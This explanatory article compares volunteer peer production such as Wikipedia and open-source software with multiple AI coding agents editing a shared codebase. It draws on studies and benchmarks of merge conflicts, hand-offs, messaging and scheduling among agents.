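# What Volunteer Projects Such as Wikipedia Teach About Coordinating Many AI Agents on One Artifact

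## What do volunteer projects and teams of AI agents have in common?

Peer production is work on a shared product by many people who choose their own tasks, without contracts or managers directing them. The best-known example is Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers have been writing since January 2001. Its English edition has more than 7 million articles, and in late 2026 about 250,000 accounts edit it in a typical month. In open-source software, the other standard example, programmers publish a program's text, its source code, so that anyone can read it and propose changes. The core of the Linux operating system, which Linus Torvalds started in 1991, was built this way. In both cases, thousands of people who mostly never meet keep changing one shared product, the artifact, and it stays usable.

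Programmers and companies now also set several AI systems to work on the same codebase or document at once, and they run into problems that Wikipedia editors know well. Edits collide, contributors undo each other's recent work, parts become inconsistent, and it is hard to say who is responsible. Volunteers have dealt with these problems for decades. How much of what they learned applies to AI systems depends on how their methods work and on the assumptions about people that those methods are based on.

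### Benkler's theory

Economists used to recognise two ways of organising work. In a firm, employees do what managers tell them. In a market, people respond to prices. In the 1930s Ronald Coase explained where one ends and the other begins: dealing on a market has costs of its own, such as drawing up and enforcing contracts, and a firm makes sense wherever giving orders is cheaper. Free software fitted neither pattern, since most of its programmers had no boss telling them what to write and no buyer offering a price for it. Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, argued that it belonged to a third way of producing things, which he named "commons-based peer production". (The penguin is the Linux mascot.)

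Benkler starts from an information problem, which is that everyone who might contribute has to work out what to do next. A price or a manager can settle that, but only after somebody has described the worker and the job well enough to put them in a contract or an instruction, and talent, interest and free time are very hard to describe. If people pick their own tasks, the person who knows most about the fit makes the decision. Because nobody needs to be hired before trying something, far more people also look over far more tasks, and unlikely good matches turn up. But people misjudge themselves, so practically every successful project, Benkler observed, has a robust way of weeding out poor contributions.

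He gave three conditions under which peer production does well:

- The work is modular, meaning that it divides into parts that people can make independently and at different times.
- Most of the parts are small, so that someone with ten spare minutes and mild interest can still finish one. A mix of sizes is better still, because it also gives keen contributors something larger to do.
- Integration is cheap. By integration Benkler meant both quality control and putting the accepted parts together into a whole.

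One of Benkler's examples meets all three almost perfectly. NASA's Clickworkers project asked volunteers to mark craters on maps of Mars. More than 85,000 people visited the site in six months, 37% of the work came from people who contributed only once, and a program averaged out the mistakes. A novel is at the opposite extreme, because readers expect its parts to fit together. Wikipedia fell somewhere between, and in 2002 its success was far from obvious. It had roughly 2,000 volunteers and 30,000 articles, and Benkler claimed only that it was neither systematically better nor worse than an established commercial encyclopedia online. He later wrote in *Peer Production and Cooperation* that by the mainstream economic theory of 1999, Wikipedia was a curiosity at best and an impossibility at worst.

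Integration is the condition that matters most for agents, and projects meet it in very different ways. Linux relies on a hierarchy of reviewers. Wikipedia, as Benkler described it, relied on a shared norm of objective writing and software that let anybody edit out violations. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) describes the decision to merge or reject a proposed change as the most tangible form of integration in open source. So peer production has never meant having no authority. Benkler expected some projects to bring back a limited hierarchy for integration alone, and he said explicitly that he did not expect peer production to replace firms or markets.

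### One edit on Wikipedia, one in a codebase

More than a decade ago, Valentyn Nefedov was twelve and a bit bored at his parents' house in a village of 235 people near Lviv, Ukraine. He walked the local roads counting garden societies, then added a sentence to the village's very short page on the Ukrainian Wikipedia saying it had 42 of them. The Citizens and Technology Lab's *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026), written by two Cornell University researchers, tells the story.

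On most Wikipedia articles, a change like his goes live as soon as the editor saves it. Some contentious or often vandalised pages are exceptions, and only experienced editors may change some of these. Saving also adds a line to the article's version history, the stored record of all its earlier versions. According to Wikipedia's help page *How to read an article history*, each line gives the date, the editor, sometimes a short summary of the change, and links for comparing that version with the previous or current one. Registered users can put an article on a watchlist, which alerts them when it changes. Anyone who objects to an edit can revert it, which restores the earlier version. Nefedov's sentence cited no source and eventually disappeared from the page.

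When the objection is less clear-cut, editors discuss it on the "Talk" page that accompanies every article. In 2023 contributors to the Ukrainian edition argued there over whether to call Petro Poroshenko, a former president, an oligarch. Nefedov, by then one of the edition's leading volunteers, suggested presenting the views of the media, scholars, Poroshenko himself and poll respondents side by side, with sources. The others agreed, and the Citizens and Technology Lab reports that the article has kept that structure since.

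A change to open-source software usually passes through more checks. Suppose a volunteer wants an address-book program to ignore capital letters when it sorts names. The project keeps its code in a repository, under a version control system such as Git, which stores each saved change along with its author, date and a message. This record is the codebase's version history. The volunteer first opens a branch, a copy of the code that can be changed without affecting the main version, and makes the change there. The volunteer then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch into the main version. Automatic tests run the program and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour, and other contributors read the new lines and comment. Finally, a maintainer, somebody with authority over that part of the code, accepts or refuses the change. If the maintainer accepts, Git merges the branch,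 combining the two lines of work into a single version.

So Wikipedia mostly publishes changes first and checks them afterwards, while software projects mostly check first. They differ because a wrong line of code can stop the whole program for everyone, whereas a wrong sentence about a village misleads a few readers until somebody notices it.

### Agents and their principals

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is an AI system that uses one to carry out tasks by itself, through tools such as a code editor. A coding agent reads the files, changes them, runs the tests, looks at the errors and tries again. The person or organisation it works for is its principal. Wikipedia has long had bots, which are programs that edit alongside people. They mostly follow fixed rules and need the community's approval before they start. A bot that corrects a known formatting error repeats one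 narrow job, but an agent can take a request in ordinary language and rewrite half a file to meet it.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways that agents come to share an artifact. In the first, a single principal has a large task. An orchestrator, which is an agent or program that sees the whole task, divides it into compatible parts and assigns them. All the parts come from one intention. A single agent could in principle do the whole task, but the principal has it divided because that is faster or gives better results.

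In the other setting there are many principals, each with their own agent and request. One developer asks for sorting that ignores capitals. Another, who doesn't know the first, asks for an option to sort in descending order. Each agent knows only its own request and may not know that any other agent is working. A single agent could do both jobs only if somebody first collected the requests. Mediratta and colleagues argue that in a codebase with thousands of principals, collecting them in one place would slow everything down and create a single point of failure.

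The setting with one principal looks much like Benkler's firm, with the orchestrator as manager. The setting with many principals is closer to Wikipedia, where people come with their own purposes and have to fit their work to what is already on the page. But unlike Wikipedia's volunteers, agents do not choose tasks out of interest or from knowledge of their own strengths, and Benkler's theory depends on that kind of choice.

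### What a shared artifact demands

Volunteer projects and teams of AI agents face the same three demands. They must keep the artifact consistent, so that its parts agree and, in software, work together. Someone must be answerable for each change and able to explain and correct it. Someone must also catch and undo harmful changes, whether mistakes or sabotage.

Benkler's idea of integration covers keeping the work consistent and catching bad work, but he said less about who answers for the work. His paper discusses contributors' names mainly as a source of reputation, and he noted that the Apache web server project, a major success at the time, did not publish them. Among volunteers, a name or pseudonym in the version history is often enough, because others can ask the person behind it. With agents, the entry may lead to the agent's own account or to that of the developer who started it,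 and the developer may never have read the lines the agent wrote.

Consistency breaks in two different ways, and it helps to see both in code. When two contributors have changed the same file, merging software compares their two versions with the last version they had in common. If only one of them changed a passage, the merged file gets that change. If both changed it, and differently, the software stops and leaves the choice to a person. This is a textual conflict. The two sorting requests can easily produce one, because each agent replaces the same line with its own:

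```
names.sort(key=str.lower)        # agent A: ignore capital letters
names.sort(reverse=descending)   # agent B: allow descending order
```

Each line is fine by itself, but keeping only one drops the other principal's request. The solution is a third line that neither agent wrote, with both settings inside the brackets. Wikipedia's software merges edits in a similar way. According to Mozilla's wiki handbook page *Edit conflict*, the software reports a conflict only when two people try to change the same few lines.

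In a semantic conflict the edits combine without complaint and the result is still wrong. Mediratta and colleagues give the example of a lookup function that returns a list while the code calling it expects a dictionary, a structure in which each value has a label. In two lines, from two different files:

```
return [name, email]             # agent A, inside the lookup function
address = lookup(42)["email"]    # agent B, in another file
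```

If one agent changes a function to return a list while another adds a line that looks up "email" in the result, the software merges both edits because they are on different lines. The program then fails when it reaches the lookup, because a list has no entry labelled "email". The same problem occurs in prose, but no error message appears. If one editor corrects a village's population in the opening sentence while another adds a paragraph further down that uses the old figure, the software accepts both edits and the article contradicts itself until a reader notices.

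### The evidence on people and on agents

Research on volunteers relies mainly on edit logs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, keeps long-term records of editors' activity and of what they produced. *How Did They Build the Free Encyclopedia?* (Ren, Zhang and Kraut, 2023) draws on 217 articles about how editors behave and coordinate, most of them on the English edition. The logs cover real work over many years, but they show which events occurred together without establishing the cause. One analysis that the Citizens and Technology Lab cites found that editors lost between half a day and two days of activity after receiving a toxic comment, but toxic comments come in the middle of quarrels, and the quarrel itself may drive people off.

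Field experiments deal with this by assigning the treatment at random. In one such trial across four language editions, volunteers working with the lab sent thanks to more than 2,700 editors. In the preliminary results, thanked editors stayed active longer and went on to send 61% more thanks to others. Trials like this take months and require the cooperation of a whole community.

Experiments on agents are much easier to control, because a researcher can run the same task again with one condition changed. Mediratta and colleagues assembled 155 pairs of coding requests. They took one request in each pair from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing set of test tasks for coding agents. They wrote the other by hand for 27 pairs and used a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to generate it for the remaining 128. They then checked that both requests in each pair could be satisfied at once. When the requests pulled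 the same code in incompatible directions, a single agent that saw both, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, satisfied 62% of the pairs. Two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, satisfied 16%. When the requests only had to agree on a shared interface, the figures were 86% and 57%. The comparison isolates the effect of working separately, but it used pairs of agents on self-contained tasks, which are very different from a project with hundreds of contributors.

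The remaining source is incident records, which companies and projects write after an agent has done damage in real use. They cover conditions that no test designer thought of. But they seldom include the number of similar runs that went well, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often runs go wrong.

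## Why do edits collide, and does taking turns prevent it?

When any two people change an artifact at the same time, their edits may collide, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. A group of n contributors has n(n−1)/2 pairs. Suppose each pair has a 5% chance of making conflicting edits. Four contributors form 6 pairs, so they can expect 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 collisions. Twenty contributors form 190 pairs and can expect 9.5 collisions, about 32 times as many for a group five times as large.

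The 5% is only an illustration, and in a real project it would vary. If the artifact grows along with the group, contributors spread out and the chance per pair falls. Wikipedia's 250,000 monthly accounts have 7 million articles to edit, so most pairs of editors never work on the same one. Modular work, Benkler's first condition, also helps by spreading contributors out. The chance rises when everyone needs to edit the same few places, such as an article about yesterday's earthquake or a file that the rest of a program depends on.

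Counting colliding pairs can also overstate the repair work. If twenty people rewrite the same paragraph, all 190 pairs of edits collide, but the first edit goes in without trouble, and the other nineteen people each have to fit theirs to the text already there.

### Collisions between people

The best-known figures for human programmers come from *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (2011). Brun, Holmes and colleagues replayed about 3,600 merges from the histories of nine open-source projects, including Rails, Perl and Git, and 16% stopped with a textual conflict. The rate ranged from 7% at jQuery, a small library for web pages, to 42% at MaNGOS, an online game server.

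Code that merged cleanly did not always work. For the three projects with tests they could run, the researchers also built and tested the program after each merge. Of 1,694 merges, 266 had textual conflicts. Another 24 merged cleanly but did not build, and 109 built but failed their tests. These 133 semantic conflicts made up a third of all conflicts and affected about 9% of the merges that Git completed without reporting a conflict. Perl had few textual conflicts (8%), yet 28% of its merges failed the tests.

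*Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which most build conflicts arose because one branch removed or changed a declaration (the line that introduces a function or variable) that the other branch still used. Programmers usually updated the leftover reference after a renaming, and often put the declaration back after a removal.

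Conflicts also last for days. The 2011 paper put the average life of a textual conflict at about ten days, which Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013) revised to three in *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*. Developers who fear a difficult merge put it off, which lets their copies diverge further and makes a conflict more likely. In an extreme case, Microsoft's Edge browser, 80.4% of the merges that brought changes from a main branch into a separately developed copy had conflicts, according to *Can Program Synthesis be Used to Learn Merge Conflict Resolutions?* (2021). Each of those merges took in everything the main branch had accumulated since the previous one. The conflict rate therefore depends on how long people wait between merges as well as on how many people there are.

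### Collisions between agents

Agents now work at the same time in many ordinary projects, often without anyone having planned it. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five brands of coding agent in 2,807 repositories. In 40% of the repositories, at least two agent requests were open at once, and 79% of all the requests overlapped in time with another one. Of the overlapping pairs, 99.5% came from two runs of the same brand.

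To see how often such pairs collide, the researchers took one pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two requests with Git. They could attempt the merge for 716 pairs. Requests from the same brand of agent conflicted 19.8% of the time. At that rate, a repository with twenty open requests would contain about 38 conflicting pairs, although rates surely differ widely between repositories. In 58% of the conflicts that Git reported, both agents had changed the same part of a file. In another 27%, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted, and in 15% both had created a file with the same name but different contents.

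Pairs of requests from different brands conflicted 41.7% of the time, but the same three researchers later warned against concluding that mixing vendors causes conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compared mixed-brand and same-brand pairs within the same 60 repositories. The gap shrank to 43% for mixed pairs against 28% for same-brand pairs, a difference small enough to be chance. Some brands also conflict more than others, whichever brand they are paired with. From the brands' own rates alone, the researchers would have expected about 37% of mixed pairs to conflict.

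Their later paper also shows that two agents' work can conflict even when they haven't edited the same file. This was true of 79 of the 167 conflicts, and it can happen when the agents start from different versions. Suppose agent A copies the code on Monday and edits the file `prices`. On Tuesday somebody else changes `prices` in the main version. Agent B copies the code on Wednesday and edits only `invoices`. Git compares both branches with Monday's version, the last one they share, so Tuesday's change to `prices` counts as part of B's branch and conflicts with A's edit. Subramanian and colleagues managed to put both agents' own edits onto a common starting version in 48 of the 79 cases, and all 48 then merged cleanly, so an outdated copy had caused those conflicts.

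In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests into the main version and found textual conflicts in 27.7% of them. The sample left out requests that maintainers had already merged, so the figure is probably too high for agents' work in general. Larger requests conflicted more often, from 10% of those that changed about 2 lines to almost 30% of those that changed about 25.

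These figures do not show that agents collide more often per edit than people do, because Brun and colleagues counted merges that developers had carried out, whereas the agent studies also included requests that nobody merged. Counts of textual conflicts also miss some problems, since Git can accept both changes when two agents do the same job in different files. Among 6,945 pairs of agent requests with nearly identical titles, Subramanian and colleagues found that 80% had no file in common.

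### Edits that work alone and fail together

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a semantic conflict that is easy to miss. A program reads prices from a database. Agent A makes it faster by adding a cache, a stored copy of prices it has already looked up, and changes the update function so that each price change also clears the cache. Agent B, who cannot see A's changes, adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Git merges the two changes without reporting a conflict. Then somebody looks up a price of 100, the new function lowers it to 80, and the next lookup still returns 100. After A's change, every price update has to clear the cache, but B's function doesn't do this because B's copy of the code had no cache to clear.

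The STALE benchmark runs the same tests on A's change alone, on B's change alone and on the two together. It counts only the tests that pass with each change alone and fail with both. In their first attempt, the researchers tested each single change only against its own task's tests, but tested the merged code against the tests for both tasks. If one agent's change broke the other task's test by itself, the failure showed up only in the merged code and was wrongly counted as a conflict. When the researchers fixed this and stopped agents from altering the tests, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared.

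The remaining interference depended heavily on where the tasks came from. The researchers took 417 pairs of related changes from the history of Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and had agents redo both halves separately. Only one of 834 runs showed interference. They also built tasks in which a script changed one of 12 real Django functions while an agent wrote code that used that function. In those tasks, 105 of 108 runs (97%) failed.

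Both results are believable, but neither shows how often edits interfere in everyday work. Reviewers had already worked on the changes in Django's history, and the researchers kept only pairs that merged cleanly, so few unresolved conflicts were left to find. The script, however, made changes designed to break the other agent's code. Mediratta and colleagues cite this work as finding interference in most tasks, but that is true only of the constructed tasks. The 9% of clean merges that broke in Brun's three projects is closer to the everyday rate, though it comes from human programmers and from histories that end in 2010.

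The constructed tasks are more useful for showing what the agents lacked. When the agent received a short, accurate message about the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded. The agents could mostly write the right code once they knew what had changed. But a script wrote that message after the change was complete, whereas agents working at the same time would have to describe code they are still writing.

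### How people take turns

Wikipedia lets everyone edit a page at the same time. When an editor saves, the software checks whether anyone else has saved the page since that editor opened it. If the two sets of changes overlap, the editor sees the current text and their own, and has to combine them by hand. Version control works the same way, as Brun and colleagues describe it. The first developer to finish can publish, and the next one cannot until a person or a tool has resolved the conflict.

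An edit conflict matters little for small edits, because the editor who saves second repeats only a minute's work, but redoing an afternoon's rewriting is maddening. Wikipedia editors who plan a long rewrite can therefore put an "in use" notice at the top of an article, asking others to hold off for a few hours. The software does not enforce the notice. It works because people read it and mostly respect it, and anyone can remove one that its author has forgotten.

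A file lock enforces turn-taking. In older version control systems such as RCS, from the 1980s, a programmer locked a file before editing it. Others could still read the file, but they could not save a new version until the programmer released the lock. This prevented collisions within the file, but everyone else who wanted to edit it had to wait, sometimes for someone who had gone home without releasing the lock. Locks on single files also don't prevent the price cache problem, since A and B may be working in different files. Programmers mostly stopped locking text files once merging software became good enough, but they still lock images and other files that software cannot merge. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tried locks with its agents and had trouble with them too.

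Open-source projects reserve tasks more often than files. A volunteer comments on an entry in the project's task list to say they are working on it, or a maintainer assigns it to them. Reserving a task keeps two people from fixing the same bug, but two different tasks can still require changes to the same line. The two developers with the sorting requests could each claim their task and still collide.

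A merge queue lets people write in parallel but integrates their changes one at a time. Maintainers add accepted changes to the queue. The software combines the first change with the current main version, runs the tests on the result and merges the change if they pass. The next change then has to pass the tests on top of that one. So a queue can keep a semantic conflict out of the main version if a test covers it. In the price example, somebody would need to have written a test that looks up a price, changes it through the bulk function and looks it up again. The queue also finds the problem only after both contributors have written their code, so one of them still has to revise their code.

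Earlier warnings can save some of that work. Brun and colleagues built a tool called Crystal, which checks for newly saved work every ten minutes, merges colleagues' versions in the background, builds the result and runs the tests. A developer can then see which colleague's changes would break the program before either has published anything. Crystal leaves the repair to the two of them, which seems to suit most programmers. *ConE* (2021), a paper on another tool that detects simultaneous edits, cites a survey in which 75% of developers preferred merging collaboratively to making the decisions alone.

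### Agents in parallel and in turn

Mediratta and colleagues tested several of these arrangements on agents. Their benchmark, ParallACT, contains the 155 pairs of requests from the comparison of one agent with two. In 85 pairs the requests are contradictory, so two separate solutions fail when software simply combines them. In the other 70 they are complementary, so one agent's code has to use the other's. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, worked on all 155, each in two different agent programs.

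In the parallel conditions, both agents start from the same copy and each knows only its own request. In the first, neither agent knows the other exists. In the second, they know about each other but cannot communicate. In the third, they can send each other messages. The synchronised version also allows messages, but the agents are told to announce their plans and check for replies at set points. In the hand-off condition, agent A finishes and agent B starts from the result. In the alternating condition, the agents take four turns, in the order A, B, A, B.

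The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the final code satisfied both requests. The number in brackets is token use relative to a single agent given both requests, so 1.5 means one and a half times as many tokens. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Condition | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight average, contradictory | Open-weight average, complementary |
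|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both requests | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) | 60% (1.00) | 72% (1.00) |
| Parallel, unaware | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) | 19% (1.02) | 53% (1.05) |
| Parallel, aware | 26% (1.14) | 60% (1.21) | 19% (0.99) | 58% (1.04) |
| Parallel, messages | 20% (1.42) | 63% (1.43) | 24% (1.30) | 66% (1.18) |
| Parallel, synchronised | 22% (1.63) | 71% (1.43) | 27% (1.52) | 64% (1.30) |
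| One hand-off | 54% (1.18) | 77% (1.12) | 60% (1.06) | 71% (0.96) |
| Four alternating turns | 50% (1.88) | 80% (1.49) | 52% (1.95) | 70% (1.73) |

Poor merging does not explain the low scores of agents working in parallel. The researchers combined each pair of results in three ways: applying both sets of edits, using Git, and having a small model trained for the purpose resolve the conflicts. A pair counted as a success if any of the three passed the tests. Lack of skill doesn't explain the scores either. When the agents could run the tests while working, a single agent running Opus 4.8 satisfied both contradictory requests 98% of the time. Two parallel agents, each with its own tests, almost always satisfied the requests separately, but their combined work passed only 38% of the time.

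The sorting requests show what goes wrong. Keeping both agents' lines, A's `names.sort(key=str.lower)` followed by B's `names.sort(reverse=descending)`, doesn't help. Take the names bob, Alice and Carol. A's line puts them in the order Alice, bob, Carol. B's line then sorts them all over again by the computer's default rule, in which every capital comes before every small letter, and with descending order switched off the result is Alice, Carol, bob. If the lines run the other way round, A's line undoes the descending order. Only a single line meets both requests:

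```
names.sort(key=str.lower, reverse=descending)
```

In a hand-off, agent B opens the file, finds `key=str.lower` already there and only has to add its own setting. A similar real pair of requests in the benchmark involved a function in Ansible, a server management tool, that checks whether a name is valid. One request tightened the rules for names, and the other added an option to allow dots. Agents running Opus 4.8 failed in every parallel condition. In one of these runs, A rewrote the function body without the new option, while B added the option to the old body. In all eight conditions where agents took turns, the second agent could build on the first one's code, and the result passed.

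A hand-off therefore recovered most of what the agents had lost by working separately, at about the same cost. With the open-weight models, it did as well as giving both requests to one agent.

### Why more turns and more history did not help

A second round of hand-offs did not repair what the first one missed. With four turns, the success rate for Opus 4.8 hardly changed on either kind of task, and the average for the open-weight models on contradictory tasks fell from 60% to 52%. The cost on contradictory tasks rose to nearly twice that of a single agent.

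The likely reason is that another turn doesn't tell an agent what the other agent was asked to do. Agent B may add its setting to A's line, or it may replace the line with its own and lose the capitals rule. If A then finds the names in the wrong order and restores its own line, the descending option disappears. Mediratta and colleagues counted a hand-off as an overwrite when the next agent removed at least half the lines the previous one had added. This happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks and 5% on complementary ones. The first agent's request survived in 37% of runs with an overwrite, compared with 73% of runs without one.

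Overwrites doubled when agents could see the version history, from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. The researchers had expected fewer, because an agent that could see who had changed a line, and when, should be more careful with it. The share of runs in which an agent restored lines that the other had removed also rose, from 15% to 39%. The transcripts suggest that the history changed how agents interpreted existing code. Without it, an agent that found a setting such as `key=str.lower` in the file sometimes treated it as the way the program worked and built on it. With the history, the agent could see that another agent had just written the line. It often compared the line with its own request, concluded that the other agent had tried to do the same job and failed, and replaced it. The history also made restoring old code easier, because an agent could bring back its earlier version with one command.

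The instructions may have encouraged the mistake. The second agent was told that another agent had already worked in the repository and that it should continue from there, but not that the other agent had a different request. The experiment therefore shows that a record of changes can mislead an agent that doesn't know what the changes were for, not that history is harmful to agents in general. Wikipedia editors can explain their changes to the next person through optional edit summaries in the version history.

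Messages could have supplied the missing purpose. Agents running Opus 4.8 discussed the code they both needed in 88% of the conversations on contradictory tasks, and they reached a concrete agreement in 59%. But they checked for messages mainly at the beginning and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread and read less than a quarter before making their first edit, much as an earlier benchmark, CooperBench, had found. Even when they reached a concrete agreement on a contradictory task, their code still conflicted in 61% of runs. Sometimes both agents wrote the design they had agreed on, but with small differences in variable names or punctuation, which Git could not merge.

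Telling each agent the other's full request and asking them to solve both together worked much better. Opus 4.8's success rate on contradictory tasks rose to 56%, slightly higher than with a hand-off, but the cost was 2.7 times that of a single agent. In 85% of these conversations, the agents decided which of them would edit the disputed code, and conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to fewer than a fifth. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, which gets the work done but still means paying for two agents.

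### The price of waiting, and scheduling instead

Taking turns works for two agents because only one has to wait. If each turn takes twenty minutes, two agents finish in forty minutes, but a hundred need more than 33 hours. Mediratta and colleagues raise the same objection to their own best result, noting that nobody in a codebase with thousands of developers can wait for everyone else.

Subramanian and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much taking turns delays work. They replayed 19,397 agent pull requests from 97 repositories and counted a collision whenever two requests that changed the same file overlapped in time. A strict first-come queue removed every collision, but it made the schedule 167% longer in the median repository. Most of that waiting was unnecessary because most requests would not have touched the same files. A hypothetical scheduler that knew all the overlaps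 in advance, and delayed only the requests involved, also removed every collision but made the schedule only 33% longer. A realistic scheduler, which had to guess the overlaps when a request opened, removed 92% of collisions and made the schedule 65% longer. The simulation assumed that waiting does not change how agents work, and it counted every overlap as a collision, though two requests can change the same file without conflicting.

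*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tests a scheduler of this kind on a benchmark called NP-Bench. Each task lists the files it will change and the interfaces it relies on. If two tasks list the same file, the first keeps it and the other has to put its work elsewhere. If one task relies on an interface that another will change, the change merges first, and the agent that depends on it learns the new interface before starting. Tasks that share no files can run at the same time.

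NP-Bench compares this schedule with no coordination and with warnings sent once a change is visible. In nine scripted scenarios, the merged code worked in one without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with the schedule. Warnings did as well as the schedule when tasks ran one after another, but when tasks ran at the same time, the warning came after the other agent had written its edit. People who take hours over a change can use a warning like Crystal's, but agents may finish in seconds or minutes. When a growing number of agents rewrote one file, warnings prevented no conflicts, and all but the first agent ran into one.

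The simulated agents followed scripts, though, and made the safe edit whenever their warning or assignment arrived in time. The nine scenarios therefore show that the scheduler works as designed, but they show little about how real agents behave. Muku ran a smaller test with live agents to examine that. One agent renamed an invoice's `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in cents, while another wrote code to add up invoices. Every run failed, both without coordination and with warnings. With the schedule, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 15 of 15 runs, GPT-5-Codex in 5 of 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 3 of 5.

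The comparison with warnings is less fair than it looks, because an agent with a warning knew only that a teammate might be editing something, while an agent with the schedule knew exactly what the new field was. A late but detailed warning might have worked as well, and Muku, who was testing a scheduler he designed, says this still needs an experiment. He also accepts the objection that tasks with no files in common cannot conflict over a file, so the test was whether agents would stay out of files assigned to others. All of them did in five runs on a simple case.

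Producing the lists is the harder problem. Muku wrote them by hand for NP-Bench, but in practice somebody has to predict which files a task will touch before work on it starts. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with a language model that saw only the titles and descriptions of two requests. It scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.74 with additional information such as timing. A scheduler that relies on such predictions will delay some harmless work and miss some collisions.

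Checking finished edits for textual conflicts is much easier. A trial merge of two requests took a median of 0.02 seconds in the researchers' logs, so checking all 190 pairs among twenty contributors would take about four seconds. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that when a check is this fast, predicting its result is pointless. But the agents have already written the code by the time a trial merge can run, and the merge would accept both halves of the price cache.

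## Do contributors coordinate better by talking or through the work itself?

In Mediratta and colleagues' tests, letting two agents exchange messages helped less than letting one start from the other's finished code. Wikipedia editors can likewise either discuss a change on an article's Talk page first or make it and leave others to respond. Researchers who study this choice usually distinguish three modes of coordination.

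In explicit coordination, contributors arrange the work through messages. In implicit coordination, a few people do most of the work and have the same idea of the intended result, so they have little need to discuss it. In stigmergic coordination, each contributor decides what to edit by looking at what others have left in the artifact. The word "stigmergy" comes from Pierre-Paul Grassé's 1959 study of termites, which build a nest by reacting to what other termites have built.

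### Three modes on one article

If an editor of English Wikipedia's article on Abraham Lincoln proposes on the Talk page to split the Civil War section, waits for replies and then splits it, that is explicit coordination. If three regulars have written most of the article and all know that it gives each battle a sentence or two, any of them can trim a newcomer's long account of Gettysburg without asking the others, which is implicit coordination. If somebody adds Lincoln's height without a source, and a passing editor notices and adds one, the coordination is stigmergic.

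*Life-cycle Changes in Modes of Coordination in Wikipedia Articles* (2018) counted 19,534 cases in this Wikipedia article where one editor changed a line that another had changed last. The second editor had replied to the first on the Talk page beforehand in only 2,443 of them (13%), and those cases involved just 71 of the article's 4,600 editors. Almost nobody discussed vandalism before repairing it. When both edits were substantial, 24% of cases followed a discussion. None of the 5,248 cases in a weaker article, "Business", followed one.

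These counts separate explicit coordination from the rest, but they don't distinguish implicit from stigmergic coordination. An editor who changes a line without discussing it may be reacting to the text or following a plan they have had for the article for years, and the edit log looks the same either way.

### More editors, and who does the writing

Kittur and Kraut (2008), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia*, studied when extra editors make an article better. They took 23,619 articles that Wikipedia editors had rated for quality at two points in time and examined what was associated with a change in the rating. They measured explicit coordination by counting edits to the Talk page. They measured implicit coordination by how unequally the editors had shared the work, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

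If ten editors have made 100 edits to an article, the Gini coefficient is the average difference between their edit counts divided by twice the average count, here 20. The average difference is taken over 100 comparisons, because each editor's count is compared with all ten counts, including their own.

- If everybody made 10 edits, every gap is zero and so is the Gini coefficient.
- If two editors made 38 each and the other eight made 3 each, 32 of the comparisons show a gap of 35. The average gap is 11.2 and the coefficient is 0.56.
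- If one editor made 91 and the rest made one each, 18 comparisons show a gap of 90. The average is 16.2 and the coefficient is 0.81.

A coefficient near 1 therefore means that a small core did nearly all the editing.

Adding editors was associated with better articles only when the editors coordinated in a way that suited the size of the group. Otherwise, it was associated with lower quality. Kraut and Kittur noted in a later paper with Bryant Lee that discussion helped small groups but was associated with worse articles in large ones. Concentrating the work in a core group helped large groups but not small ones. Both methods helped most while an article was still taking shape.

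This is probably because a message only works if people read it. Five editors can all follow a thread on the Talk page, but in a group of five hundred, most never open it, and those who do have to read a lot before making a small change. A core group's decisions are easier to find because they are in the article. An editor who sees sections on early life, career and death knows where to put a new fact. If this is right, concentration helps large groups partly through stigmergy, because the core writes the structure that everyone else responds to.

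### Tasks that depend on each other

The later paper, *Coordination in Collective Intelligence* (Kittur, Lee and Kraut, 2009), tested whether the kind of task matters. Anyone can correct a spelling mistake without reading the rest of the article, but merging two sections requires attention to most of the text, and several people doing it at once will probably get in each other's way. Software managers know this problem as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

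The researchers scored 20 articles about American rock singers for coverage, which people can improve independently, and for readability, which depends on how the parts fit together. Articles with more editors had better coverage on an automatic measure that added up words, links, references and images. When people checked the articles for ten particular facts, the advantage was too small to be certain. Readability got slightly worse with more editors, but how much worse depended on the Gini coefficient, which averaged 0.37. Their regression gives:

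change in readability per doubling of editors = −0.276 + 2.869 × (Gini − 0.37)

At an average Gini coefficient, doubling the number of editors went with a drop in readability of about 0.28 points, compared with an average score of 9.25. The drop was 0.68 points at a coefficient of 0.23, where the work was spread more evenly, but at 0.51, where it was more concentrated, readability rose by 0.13 points. The change was zero at about 0.47, which lies between the even split and the article with two dominant editors in the example above. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 articles, and the drop at the average coefficient could be due to chance.

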